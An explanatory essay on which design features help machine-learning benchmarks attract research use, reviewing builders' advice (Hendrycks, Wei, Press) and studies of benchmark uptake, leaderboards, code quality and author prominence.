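# Design features that make a benchmark attract research effort

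## What a benchmark is and why few of them are used

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed task for comparing systems. It consists of a test set of questions or problems, a metric that turns a system's answers into a score, and rules for running and scoring the systems. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the practice as a simple trick: split the data in two, let model builders do whatever they like with the training part, rank their models on the test part, and let them compete.

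Researchers have published thousands of benchmarks, but a small share receive most of the work. A benchmark's uptake is the amount of work other people do on it, including the results they report, the methods they build for it, and its appearances in announcements of new models. Uptake is separate from quality, since a careful test can go unused for years while a whole field optimises for a flawed one. Uptake matters because a widely used benchmark helps determine what a field works on. *Evaluation for Change* (2022) argues that evaluations do this in language research by turning a general wish about how systems should behave into a concrete objective that researchers can coordinate on.

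### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose a group writes 1,000 questions about reading railway timetables, each with four possible answers, one of them correct. The questions and the answer key are the test set, and the metric is accuracy, the percentage of questions that a system gets right. The group also needs a prompt, the text that gives a language model each question and tells it how to format the answer, and a harness, the software that runs a model through the questions and scores it. The group will probably try a simple method or two and publish the scores as baselines for others to beat. It may also keep a leaderboard, a public ranking of scores. Older benchmarks usually came with a training set too. *The Ideal Benchmark* (Hoehing, 2025) explains that most current ones do not, because developers now want to know how a general-purpose model performs without special preparation.

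Random guessing gets 25% of the timetable questions right on average, which is the benchmark's floor. The ceiling is the highest score the test set permits, which is often lower than 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 30 of the 1,000 questions, a system that reads timetables perfectly scores 97%. Hoehing points out that a system can exceed this ceiling only by overfitting, in effect by learning the benchmark's mistakes.

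Suppose the best system scores 55% when the benchmark comes out. This launch score leaves 42 points of headroom, the distance between the best current score and the ceiling. Later, three leading systems score 95.2%, 95.6% and 96.0%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 95% is about 0.7 points, so the order of the three systems could easily be due to chance. The benchmark has reached saturation, meaning that top scores are so close to the ceiling that they no longer separate systems. A builder has little time to find users before this happens. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, one speaker puts the time to saturation at months for most benchmarks and a year or two for very good ones.

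### Competition for researchers' time

A researcher who takes up a new benchmark has to install it, run it on several models and find room for it in a paper. This is worthwhile only if it produces a result that reviewers will accept or an employer will value, which usually means improving on an earlier score. If the possible improvement is small or would take a month of engineering, the researcher has better uses for the time, even if the benchmark's questions are good.

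Much of the advice to benchmark builders follows from this. Hoehing warns that a benchmark with several headline metrics is hard to fit into other people's results tables. Jason Wei, a language-model researcher, writes that one of the best incentives for using a benchmark is a manager who cares about it.

Companies are selective as well. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and found 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The few in wide use included GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and AIME 2025 (a school mathematics competition). The count includes only benchmarks that appeared in at least one announcement, so it omits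 the many that no developer picked.

### Who gives the advice

The best-known advice comes from people whose own benchmarks became widely used. One of them is Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. He contributed MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and MATH, a set of competition problems. He explained what he thinks makes a benchmark succeed in the Center's *Devising ML Metrics*, which he drafted in 2022 with Thomas Woodside, the Center's first employee.

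In *Successful language model evals* (2024), Wei counts a benchmark as successful if breakthrough papers use it and the community trusts it ("eval" is a common short form for an evaluation benchmark). His five main examples are GLUE with its successor SuperGLUE, MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval. Two of these, MMLU and MATH, are Hendrycks's. Wei calls two of his own benchmarks, MGSM and BBH, decent but not among the best, although several large developers have used them. He also mentions his benchmark of tissue images, which collected only 40 citations.

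SWE-bench, co-created by Ofir Press, tests whether a model can repair real software. According to UW-Madison Data Science's *SWE-bench*, each task gives the model a problem report from the code-hosting site GitHub and the code as it stood at the time. The model writes a change to the code, and the score is the percentage of reports for which the change passes the full set of tests. The original version has 2,294 tasks. Researchers ignored SWE-bench at first, according to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap* (2025), but Press lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among its users. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the human-checked subset because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, as it explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

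The advice that others repeat from Press's blog post, *How to Build Good Language Modeling Benchmarks*, is about difficulty. Chen, in *State of Benchmarks*, quotes him as telling builders to "think of benchmarks that would have systems achieving -200% at launch", meaning questions so hard that a model three times as good would still score zero. In a June 2026 essay, *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, Shashwat Goel disputes the emphasis on low launch scores. He worries more about shortcuts, which are ways to raise the score without gaining the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. He credits Press with the same warning, but notes that it appears under "Bonus and other guidelines", where readers tend to miss it.

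The table lists the features that each author names. The entries for Press rest on Chen's and Goel's quotations.

| Feature | Hendrycks and Woodside | Wei | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Connection with a real problem | Something central to intelligence, such as mathematics or exam questions | |
| Difficulty | Low scores at launch | No early saturation | Press: zero even after large gains. Hoehing: significant room for improvement |
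| Metric | A single standard number with a clear floor and ceiling | A single number whose meaning is easy to grasp | Hoehing: one primary metric |
| Size of test set | Usually a few thousand examples | At least 1,000 | Hoehing: often a few hundred |
| Correctness | Objective scoring | Few errors in the answer key, very reliable grading | Hoehing: a small set that the builders check themselves |
| Effort to run | Clean code, no human graders | Little work to run, few subsets | Hoehing: support in a common evaluation framework |
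| Visible progress | A trivial baseline and a better method in the launch paper | A big paper that claims a victory | |
| Resistance to shortcuts and leaks | Many sources of variety in the data | A private test set beside the public one | Press: a further guideline. Goel: the main concern |
| Promotion | | Offers to run it for others, support from managers | |

The overlap is considerable, but the evidence is testimony from a few people, most of whom created successful benchmarks. Hendrycks and Woodside give no counts or comparison group, and a feature that MMLU and MATH share may be just as common among benchmarks that nobody uses. Wei partly addresses this problem by also naming benchmarks that disappointed and explaining why he thinks they did. One of his favourites is BIG-Bench, a very large collection of tasks, which he believes was not widely used because it was so hard to run.

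### Why one weak feature may be enough

Hendrycks and Woodside argue that benchmarks rarely succeed because the effects of a benchmark's features multiply, so a deficiency in any one of them may keep the benchmark from having any impact. Their examples of these features are ease of use, cost of evaluation, connection with a real problem, tractability, difficulty of gaming, and the feasibility of new methods that beat the best score.

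They give no formula, so the following numbers are only an illustration. If each of the six features is rated from 0 to 1 and uptake is proportional to the product of the ratings, a benchmark rated 0.9 on every feature scores 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If one rating drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or about 0.06, a ninth of what it was. Averaging the ratings would instead give a fall from 0.9 to 0.77. Multiplication also favors improving the weak feature, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles uptake, while raising one of the others from 0.9 to 1 adds only 11%.

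Multiplication also turns modest differences into very unequal outcomes. If each of the six features is equally likely to score 0.9 or 0.3 (again an illustration), one benchmark in 64 will score 0.9 on all six. Its product will be 27 times that of a typical benchmark, which scores 0.9 on three features and 0.3 on the other three.

The model gives every feature the same weight and assumes that all users want the same things. The 27-fold gap also depends on the features varying independently, which they often do not. Harder tasks tend to take longer to run, so raising the difficulty may also raise the cost. The model also leaves out timing and rival benchmarks. Most importantly, it needs a scale that defines what 0.1 means, and the two authors do not provide one.

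At least one benchmark, GPQA, fits this argument poorly. Wei complains that its scores fluctuate with the wording of the prompt, which makes it hard to use. Yet its subset GPQA Diamond is among the few benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in wide use. Either the noise is a milder defect than Wei suggests, or a benchmark's other strengths can make up for more than the argument allows. The safer reading is that only some defects keep a benchmark from being widely used, and that a builder needs evidence on each feature to know which ones do.

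### Why use attracts use

The other half of the theory is preferential attachment, which means that the benchmarks with the most users are the most likely to gain more. Researchers need to compare a new method with existing ones, and if twenty groups have published scores on a benchmark, a single run on it gives twenty comparisons. Reviewers already know the benchmark, so researchers don't have to justify choosing it. Their paper then adds another score for later researchers to compare against.

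Pólya's urn, a standard model from probability theory, shows how much this can depend on luck. Suppose two equally good benchmarks have one user each, and each newcomer picks one with probability proportional to its current number of users. The shares eventually settle at a random split, and 95 to 5 is as likely as 50 to 50. If one benchmark instead starts with ten users and the other with one, the larger one ends up with 91% of users on average. The first few users therefore affect the outcome far more than the same number would later, so a builder has good reason to work hard to attract them.

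Either mechanism could produce the heavy-tailed distribution of benchmark use on Papers With Code, a website that collected published results, so it is difficult to tell from usage figures alone which one is at work. An early lead also doesn't last forever. Wei recalls that nearly every language-processing paper of the period used GLUE or SuperGLUE, until scores saturated, large gains became hard to show, and people stopped using them.

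### A field without a standard benchmark

Earth observation research has not settled on a few standard benchmarks, although preferential attachment suggests that a field eventually will. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 on models pretrained on satellite imagery and similar data. The papers contained 1,046 evaluations on 401 benchmarks, an average of 2.6 per benchmark. The three most popular benchmarks, EuroSAT, NWPU-RESISC45 and AID, together accounted for 10.6% of the evaluations.

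Use is still far from equal. The three most used of the 401 benchmarks had about fourteen times the 0.7% of evaluations they would have had if use were even. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all benchmarks get the same use and 1 when a single benchmark gets everything, was 0.51. Even the most popular benchmarks are not used throughout the field. Of the 143 papers for which Corley and colleagues could compute the overlap, 50 used none of the ten most popular. The Gini coefficient has been stable since 2023, and the number of benchmarks that appear in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025, though some of that increase may reflect a growing literature. Language models extracted the data from the papers, with human checks, so the counts probably contain small errors, but these would hardly change the results.

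Part of the explanation must be that tasks in the field differ. A model for crop mapping and a model for flood mapping may need different sensors, resolutions and labels, so no single test suits both. Corley and colleagues also point to the lack of a shared harness. The field has collections of datasets, but each group writes its own code to train and score models on them. In 252 cases, two or more papers reported results for the same model on the same benchmark under nominally the same protocol. The median difference between results was only 0.1 percentage points, but in 47 cases it was at least 5. For one model on one crop-mapping benchmark, the published scores were 30.1 and 62.2.

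Gaps of that size would weaken preferential attachment, because twenty earlier scores are of little use to a newcomer who cannot tell whether they are comparable with a fresh run. The most popular benchmark then has less of an advantage over one that the newcomer has just made. This explanation, which the audit does not test, would fit the contrast that the paper draws with language models, where many groups run the same public harness and one laboratory can use another's score as a baseline.

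## What studies of uptake have measured

Research in most areas of machine learning appears to be more concentrated on a few datasets than research in Earth observation. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used Papers With Code records, downloaded in June 2021, to examine the use of 2,063 datasets in 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis. A dataset is the collection of examples behind a benchmark, and several benchmarks can share one. They computed a Gini coefficient for each task and year, and the median across tasks had reached 0.60 by 2020. A regression that held the size and age of tasks constant estimated a rise of 0.11 since 2015. The comparison with the 0.51 for Earth observation is rough because that figure treats a whole field as one task.

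Dataset use is concentrated even though new datasets are plentiful. In the median task, researchers had built 62.5% of the datasets specifically for that task, but datasets imported from other tasks accounted for 57.8% of use. Combining these medians would give an imported dataset more than twice the use of one built for the task. In image generation, for example, only 7.49% of papers used a dataset built for that task. Part of this is a selection effect, because researchers tend to import datasets that are already widely used elsewhere. Language research was an exception. Imports made up only 27.4% of use in the median language task, so builders of language benchmarks faced less competition from other tasks' datasets.

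Koch and colleagues found that twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses they could trace to an institution. They suggest a "Matthew effect", in which fame brings further attention. But this share does not show how likely a new dataset from one of the twelve is to be widely used, because a few huge successes among many failures could produce the same share.

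In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) counted 3,765 individual computer vision and language processing benchmarks with at least one published result on the same website. Only 1,935 of these, or 51%, had results at three or more different times. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 21% or 22% attracted as many papers as all the others together.

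### Popular and neglected datasets from 2018

Builders' advice can only be tested on a sample that includes neglected datasets, and Ott and colleagues assembled a small one. For each of the two fields, they ranked the 2018 datasets by the number of papers that reported results on them, then split the ranking so that each part accounted for roughly half of the total use. They took the ten most used datasets from the upper part, then drew a random subset of the lower part and kept the ten least used. This gave 20 heavily used and 20 little-used datasets across the two fields.

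| Feature | Heavily used (20) | Little used (20) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers reporting results, median (range) | 14 (9–22) | 2 (1–3) | under 0.001 |
| Dedicated leaderboard | 35% | 0% | 0.002 |
| Task types, median (range) | 2 (1–5) | 1 (1–2) | 0.007 |
| Sub-benchmarks, median (range) | 2 (1–8) | 1 (1–1) | 0.015 |
| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% | 0.024 |
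| Institutions among the authors, median (range) | 2 (1–8) | 1 (1–6) | 0.310 |
| Origin in a competition | 10% | 15% | 0.322 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature had no connection with use. A one-sided test counts only differences in one direction, which halves the p-value, and researchers should fix that direction in advance. The competition row suggests that Ott and colleagues did not. They expected competitions to help, but the difference ran the other way, and a test in the expected direction would have given about 0.68 instead of 0.322. Doubling all the p-values is safer. With a standard correction for testing six features at once, only the leaderboard difference then stays below 0.05.

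The null results are just as uncertain. Two of the 20 heavily used datasets came from competitions, compared with three of the 20 little-used ones. With groups this small, the true share from competitions could plausibly be anywhere from 25 percentage points lower to 15 points higher among heavily used datasets than among little-used ones, so the comparison gives little evidence on whether a competition helps.

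The count of task types has a different problem, because it includes tasks that the builders never planned and other researchers added later. A dataset with twenty papers has had more opportunity to collect five task types than a dataset with two, so a higher count may be a result of popularity. Sub-benchmarks have less of this problem because the builders usually define them at release.

Leaderboards are the most promising feature in the table, but 13 of the 20 heavily used datasets had none of their own. This is a little surprising, because *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) counts a public leaderboard among the four components of a benchmark. Part of the explanation is that Papers With Code ranked results for any dataset, whether or not its builders kept a leaderboard. A dedicated leaderboard may mostly indicate that the builders put in more work. Ott and colleagues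 call it a proxy for a more elaborate and user-friendly setup.

The sampling may also exaggerate the importance of leaderboards. Suppose that 35% of the datasets above the cut have a leaderboard, and 10% of those below it. A random sample of 20 from below the cut would contain no leaderboards about one time in eight. Because most datasets lie below the cut, a dataset with a leaderboard would have an even chance of ending up above it, compared with about one in six for a dataset without. A leaderboard would then be well worth a builder's effort, but it would matter less than a comparison of 35% with 0% suggests.

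Ott and colleagues list publication in a top conference or journal as one of their seven hypotheses, but the results table has no row for it in either the published article or the preprint. The study therefore offers no evidence on whether venue matters.

Even the most "heavily used" dataset in the sample had only 22 papers with results on the website, so the comparison is between datasets with some users and datasets with almost none. The findings may not apply to the difference between a solid benchmark and one as widely used as MMLU.

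Ott and colleagues recommend versatile benchmarks with several sub-benchmarks and a leaderboard, and these recommendations follow from their table. Contrary to Hendrycks, Woodside and Wei, they also advise against combining results into a single metric. They base this advice on the concern that researchers over-optimise for a single number, not on their comparison, which did not include metrics as a feature. That concern is about a benchmark's effect on a field once people use it, so a builder can share it and still believe that a single number attracts users.

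The advice on sub-benchmarks is numerically compatible with Wei's preference for few subsets, though the two seem to conflict. The heavily used datasets had a median of two sub-benchmarks and a maximum of eight. BIG-Bench has more than 200. Ott and colleagues mention it as an extreme way to postpone saturation, and Wei thinks it was too hard to run.

### Safety benchmarks and their authors

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 language model safety benchmarks released between November 2022 and November 2024. Thirteen concern hallucination (plausible but false output), twelve concern jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and six concern prompt injection (text that diverts a model from its original instructions). The main measure of uptake was citation density, the average number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. Dividing by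 time keeps older benchmarks from scoring higher merely because they have had longer to collect citations.

The clearest result links a benchmark's citation density to its authors' h-indexes. A researcher has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have at least 40 citations each. Chu and colleagues took the highest h-index among each benchmark's authors and found a rank correlation of 0.71 with citation density, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. With only 31 benchmarks, the plausible range runs from about 0.45 to 0.85, though even 0.45 is a substantial association.

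Code quality showed no comparable link. Chu and colleagues used two programs that grade code without running it, and recorded how often the builders updated the code and how fast they replied to questions. None of these indicators correlated significantly with any measure of uptake. But only 27 of the benchmarks had a public repository, and in a sample that small a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests. The result is evidence against a strong link between code quality and citations, but the study could have missed a modest one.

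To test whether the code worked, two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each repository, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging, and the study kept the better outcome. The example scripts ran for 68% of the benchmarks, but for only 39% without modifications. Another 10% had scripts that did not run, and the rest had no code to try. Benchmarks with runnable code had significantly higher citation density than those without accessible code (p = 0.004).

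For a builder deciding whether to spend another week on bugs, the relevant comparison is between working and broken code. That difference was not significant, but only about three benchmarks had broken code, so the test had little chance of detecting one. Benchmarks whose code ran without changes were cited significantly more than those with no code (p = 0.005), while benchmarks whose code needed changes were not. This hints that easy installation matters, but the difference between those two kinds of working code was not significant either. The tests support the claim that benchmarks with working code attract more citations than benchmarks with no code, which is weaker than Chu and colleagues' conclusion that the community rewards code that works.

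Their survey of 42 safety researchers gives some indirect support for the stronger claim. Thirty-eight wanted a minimal example they could run, and 36 would accept code that needed some debugging. Thirty-two usually spend less than two hours judging whether a repository is usable. In the study's trials, getting an example to run took about two hours on average, so many users would presumably give up on the slower half of the examples. However, the survey relies on researchers' descriptions of their own habits, and the 42 volunteers may not be typical.

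Publication status was not significant (p = 0.072), but the comparison divided 31 papers among leading conferences, other conferences, and workshops or preprints, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Of the survey respondents, 17 thought that venue affects a paper's influence and 21 thought that it does not. There was no sign that industry involvement made a difference (p = 0.834). This doesn't contradict the result for top institutions in the 2018 datasets, because the industry comparison covers any company and leaves out universities.

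### What the counts miss

Chu and colleagues point out that no central record lists the benchmarks researchers run, so studies of uptake have to rely on indirect measures. Citations are the easiest to collect, but researchers can cite a benchmark as background, as an example of a problem, or as one of twenty related works without running it.

Ott and colleagues checked how often papers that cite a benchmark report results on it. They picked 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read 365 of the citing papers. Only a small fraction reported results on the benchmark, and 14 (3.8%) reported a new best result. Those 14 undercount the benchmark's users, since a paper can run a benchmark without setting a record.

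Citations can also overstate a dataset's use because researchers may cite the paper that introduced it for a different contribution, without using the data. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for neuromorphic computing (hardware and sensors modelled on the nervous system), notes that some papers introduce a dataset alongside a more important contribution.

The correlation of 0.71 between h-index and citation density is weaker evidence of use because both measures are built from citations. Prominent researchers have large audiences that cite all kinds of papers they write, so the correlation would appear even if those audiences ran the benchmarks no more often than anyone else. GitHub stars, which users give to repositories they like or want to find again, provide a partial check. The number of stars correlated at 0.58 with the total citations of the most cited author. This makes a pure citation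 effect less likely, but giving a star takes one click and doesn't prove use either.

The two measures of popularity, star density and citation density, also correlated at only 0.47 across the safety benchmarks. Chu and colleagues compared these benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same safety problems and found that the benchmarks tended to have more stars but not significantly more citations.

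Counting published results comes closer to measuring uptake, but the records are incomplete. Papers With Code listed 95 papers with new best results for the 20 random datasets, while the estimate from the sample of 365 was about 291. Ott and colleagues conclude that the website covered roughly a third of such papers. Because the estimate is based on 14 papers, the true share could be between a fifth and a half.

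Gaps of this size make benchmarks look more neglected than they are. Suppose five papers report results on a benchmark, and each has a one-in-three chance of appearing on the website. If the benchmark appears there at all, it has only a 24% chance of showing three or more results. Some of the 49% of benchmarks that had fewer than three results must have been undercounted in this way, and others were probably too new. Koch and colleagues also found that the website sometimes wrongly linked a paper to a dataset because the dataset's name appeared several times in the text. They removed links where the paper and the dataset had no task in common.

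Announcements of current language models are a useful additional source, since developers choose which results to publicize in them. The largest count described here covers 139 releases in 2025, in which most benchmarks were reported by only one developer. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter filter. It starts from the main results tables in five release reports, including those for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and keeps only benchmarks that appear in at least two, on the grounds that several developers have independently chosen them as evidence of what their models can do.

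Developers' choices of which benchmarks to report are probably not fully independent. A developer that wants to show an advantage over a rival needs benchmarks on which the rival has published scores, so the benchmarks one company reports influence what others report. Developers also have a reason to leave out benchmarks on which their model does badly, and they may run others internally without publishing the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a public database of reported results that lists the number of models and benchmarks for each developer. The database should make counts across developers easier to repeat, though it can't include unpublished results.

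### Confounding and the missing failures

The 2018 comparison and the safety study both link uptake to well-known builders, but neither can show why. A famous name may itself attract users. Well-known groups may also write better questions, because they have more money for annotation and a better sense of what the field will want next. They also have more colleagues and former students who might try a benchmark early, which matters a great deal if researchers are drawn to benchmarks that others already use.

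If researchers adopt a benchmark mainly because its authors are prominent, an unknown builder gains little by imitating the design of MMLU and would do better to find a prominent co-author. An unknown builder can compete if adoption depends mainly on the quality of the questions. Chu and colleagues found no significant relation between the authors' prominence and the quality of their code, which makes it less likely that prominent authors attract users by writing cleaner code. The researchers had no good measure of question quality and say they cannot separate its effect from that of reputation.

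Chu and colleagues did try a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It had eight factors and only 31 benchmarks, although a common rule of thumb is to have about ten observations per factor. The estimated effect was strongly positive for the h-index of the most prominent author and strongly negative for the highest citation count, even though these two numbers usually rise together. Chu and colleagues attribute the negative effect to this overlap and to the small sample, and they draw no conclusions from the model.

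The advice from successful builders can be misleading because it lacks a comparison group. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 benchmarks have a single clear metric, and that 20 benchmarks become popular, 18 of them with such a metric. Anyone who interviews the 20 successful builders will correctly learn that 90% of them had a single clear metric. Yet the feature makes no difference in this example, because 2% of benchmarks become popular with or without it.

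The quantitative studies reduce this problem but do not remove it. Ott and colleagues included only datasets with at least one result on Papers With Code, and Koch and colleagues dropped datasets that nobody but their creators had used. All 31 safety benchmarks appeared in volunteer-curated GitHub lists, so they had already attracted some notice. Failures can be informative even when a dataset starts with an advantage. In learning analytics, the study of data about students, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found a prize-winning dataset that only one paper in its sample had used.

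Leaving out benchmarks with no users could hide the features that help a benchmark get its first user. If a broken installation script drives away every potential user, the benchmark never enters the data, and installation will seem to matter less than it does. A better study would record the features of every benchmark in a field at release, before anyone knows which will succeed, and then count the papers that report scores on each over the next few years. To reliably detect a difference like 50% versus 20%, it would also need nearly 40 benchmarks in each group, about twice as many as in the 2018 comparison.

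## Choosing a task that researchers care about

None of these studies rated how much researchers cared about a benchmark's task, so advice on choosing a task rests mostly on the experience of people who have built benchmarks. Hendrycks and Woodside give the most detailed account in their Center for AI Safety guide. They think most of the intellectual difficulty is in finding an idea that will work as a benchmark, and that producing the data afterwards is mostly "grunt work". They say researchers who confuse the two jobs wrongly assume they can easily create a benchmark that will mobilise a field.

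### From a vague aim to a small problem

A benchmark's builder first has to know the people who might use it. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend doing research in the area, talking to others who work there and learning what it is like to use a benchmark. They also recommend copying features of successful benchmarks, even when the purpose of those features is unclear. For example, the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet has many categories, and it took about a decade to become obvious that this made it harder to game.

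The builder then has to find out what researchers mean by the concept. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest collecting the phrases that researchers use for it, putting them in a word cloud, and asking what share of them a proposed task would address. Suppose the concept is planning, and interviews yield 50 phrases: 20 about putting steps in a workable order, 15 about recovering when a step fails, 10 about staying within a budget, and 5 about other things. A scheduling puzzle with a budget would cover 30 of the 50. A simulated railway journey, in which the model buys tickets within a budget and has to rebook after a cancellation, would cover 45. The count is crude, but it lets the builder see that the puzzle omits recovery from failed steps before spending money on data.

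Hendrycks and Woodside call a task of this kind a microcosm. It should be simple enough to score and improve on, and progress on it should help with the broader problem. The simulated journey leaves out real payments and station staff, but early choices still restrict later ones and plans still go wrong, which is what makes planning hard. If only human judges can decide whether an answer is good, Hendrycks and Woodside take this as a sign that the builder has no well-formed idea of good performance. LMSYS, which ranks chat models by people's votes between pairs of answers, is one prominent exception. Wei reports that engineers with a software or product background consider it the gold standard, but that nobody is quite sure what the votes measure.

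Most ideas will be bad or premature, so Hendrycks and Woodside advise against pursuing the first one. They prefer to keep several in mind until an advance makes one feasible. For example, if current models cannot operate a booking system at all, every model will fail the railway task at the first ticket, and the scores will not measure planning. The same task may be useful a year later if models can book tickets by then.

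### Specialisms and sources of data

Hendrycks and Woodside warn against benchmarks that combine reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), language processing and computer vision, because few researchers are skilled in all three. If a third of researchers had each skill independently, only one in 27 would have all three, though real skills overlap more than this. The example is dated, since many current general-purpose models handle both text and images, but the warning still applies to tasks that require, for example, both a chemistry simulator and a robot arm.

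This advice is compatible with the finding that the heavily used datasets from 2018 covered more types of task. If a dataset supports three separate tasks, three groups of researchers have a reason to use it, but most members of each group may be unable to work on a single task that requires all three specialisms.

Hendrycks and Woodside prefer varied data written by people to data generated by a program. They compare handwritten mathematical word problems with problems from an algorithm, which can produce infinitely many. But drawing a coefficient at random adds only one dimension of variety, and a system that has learned the underlying method can solve them all. In the railway task, a generator could vary prices and departure times endlessly, but real travellers would also ask about closed stations, folding bicycles and a child without a ticket. Such variety makes it harder to raise the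 score with a narrow trick, and more likely that the benchmark measures something about the real problem. The disadvantage is contamination, because a model may have been trained on the travellers' questions and the replies.

### What a good score means

Wei judges a task by whether a high score would "mean something significant and easily understandable". His examples are superhuman performance and solving grade-school mathematics problems. People can see why either matters without knowing about language models.

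Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, fail this test in Wei's opinion. *One Prompt is not Enough* (2024) reproduces an item from each. In the first, the model has to pick a film similar to *Forrest Gump*, *The Silence of the Lambs*, *Seven* and *Fargo*, and the correct option is *Schindler's List* rather than *Gandhi*, *Dogfight* or *Repo Man*. In the second, it has to add the missing closing bracket to a nested sequence. Wei concedes that these tasks were challenging and that scores rose with model size, so they separated strong models from weak ones. But nobody could draw a substantive conclusion about a model's intelligence from how well it picks similar films. Large developers still used BIG-Bench Hard as a whole, which suggests that a suite can attract users despite a few tasks of this kind.

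Even when a high score would mean something impressive, a benchmark attracts little work if few researchers care about its task. Wei's histopathology benchmark (images of tissue seen through a microscope), which has about 40 citations, did not catch on outside medical image analysis. He does not name it, but the description fits MHIST, which he co-authored. *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues, 2021) introduced MHIST as a small, convenient test for trying ideas quickly. It contains 3,152 images of growths in the colon, and a model has to decide whether each is of a typically benign type or a precancerous one. Seven pathologists labelled every image, and the majority decided the answer. The files take up less than 400 megabytes, and a standard network trains on them in six minutes on one graphics card.

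MHIST therefore followed much of the usual advice. The task was clear and medically important, the test took little computing to run, and the launch paper included baselines. Its creators said they hoped to attract computer vision researchers from outside medicine, so its failure to do so is informative. But the failure has other possible explanations. Users had to complete an agreement form to get the data. The launch paper also reported a score of 92.7 on a metric with a floor of 50 and a ceiling of 100, which left little room for improvement. And 40 citations may be respectable for histopathology; Wei gives no comparison with similar datasets. He concludes only that a builder in a specialised field should design for what its experts value and not expect wide popularity.

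The case is also an exception to another rule of thumb from Hendrycks and Woodside, who suspect that an idea may be poor if there is no relevant data on the internet. Medical images are scarce because most hospitals cannot scan slides in large numbers, pathologists have little time to label them, and ethics boards may be reluctant to approve the release of the images.

### Salience and novelty as numbers

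*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) replaces some of this judgement with formulas. It searches automatically for benchmark topics that meet criteria set in advance. The criteria in the first version (2024) are salience, novelty and difficulty.

Salience is the importance of a topic. For example, the Second World War is more salient than a random day in history. A topic scores 1 if it is salient and 0 if it is not. For factual knowledge, a topic counts as salient if its Wikipedia page has at least 500,000 views, while for mathematics the researchers decide by hand.

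Novelty measures how far a benchmark changes the ranking of models. The calculation starts with a group of models that have scores on both the existing benchmarks and the new one. A regression predicts each model's new score from its old ones, and the novelty of the benchmark is

novelty = 1 − rank correlation between predicted and actual scores.

Suppose the regression predicts that five models will finish in the order A, B, C, D, E. If only B and C swap places in the actual order, the Spearman rank correlation is 0.9 and the novelty is 0.1. If E comes first and the others keep their order, the correlation is 0 and the novelty is 1.

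Neither number is a good guide to whether researchers will adopt a benchmark. Page views measure the general public's interest in a topic rather than in an ability. *Forrest Gump* would presumably pass the threshold easily, yet Wei considers film recommendation a pointless test. Novelty is unreliable because errors in the answer key or a very small test set also make rankings unpredictable, so a benchmark that ranked models at random would look highly novel.

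Low novelty may not put researchers off a benchmark. They might even trust it more if its ranking agrees with what they already believe, and a score on familiar exam questions is easier to explain than a surprising reversal in rankings on an obscure topic. Novelty is better used to check whether a new benchmark adds information.

### Interest that arrives after release

A task that few people care about when its benchmark is released can become popular later. Wei gives coding as an example. OpenAI invested heavily in language models that write programs, and he believes that many more people became interested after the success of its Codex model and of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. He offers no figures, but the early neglect of SWE-bench fits this pattern. OpenAI also had an advantage that few benchmark builders have, because it published its coding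 benchmark, HumanEval, together with Codex and so helped create the interest that the benchmark benefited from.

A single argument among researchers can sometimes make a benchmark popular. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes a task from 2016 that tests whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". It became more popular from 2018, when researchers used it to argue that recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, handled hierarchical structure better than the newer Transformers. The task's creators could hardly have planned this, but a builder can keep an unpopular benchmark in working order so that it is ready if researchers become interested in the topic.

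### Fashion and the benchmark lottery

Benchmark builders who want their work adopted have good reason to choose tasks that researchers already care about. Ruder observes in *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* that recent language benchmarks have done this in two ways. GLUE and the multilingual XTREME selected a representative set of standard tasks, while SuperGLUE and BIG-Bench invited proposals from the community. Inviting proposals doesn't guarantee adoption, since, according to Wei, BIG-Bench was too laborious for most researchers to run.

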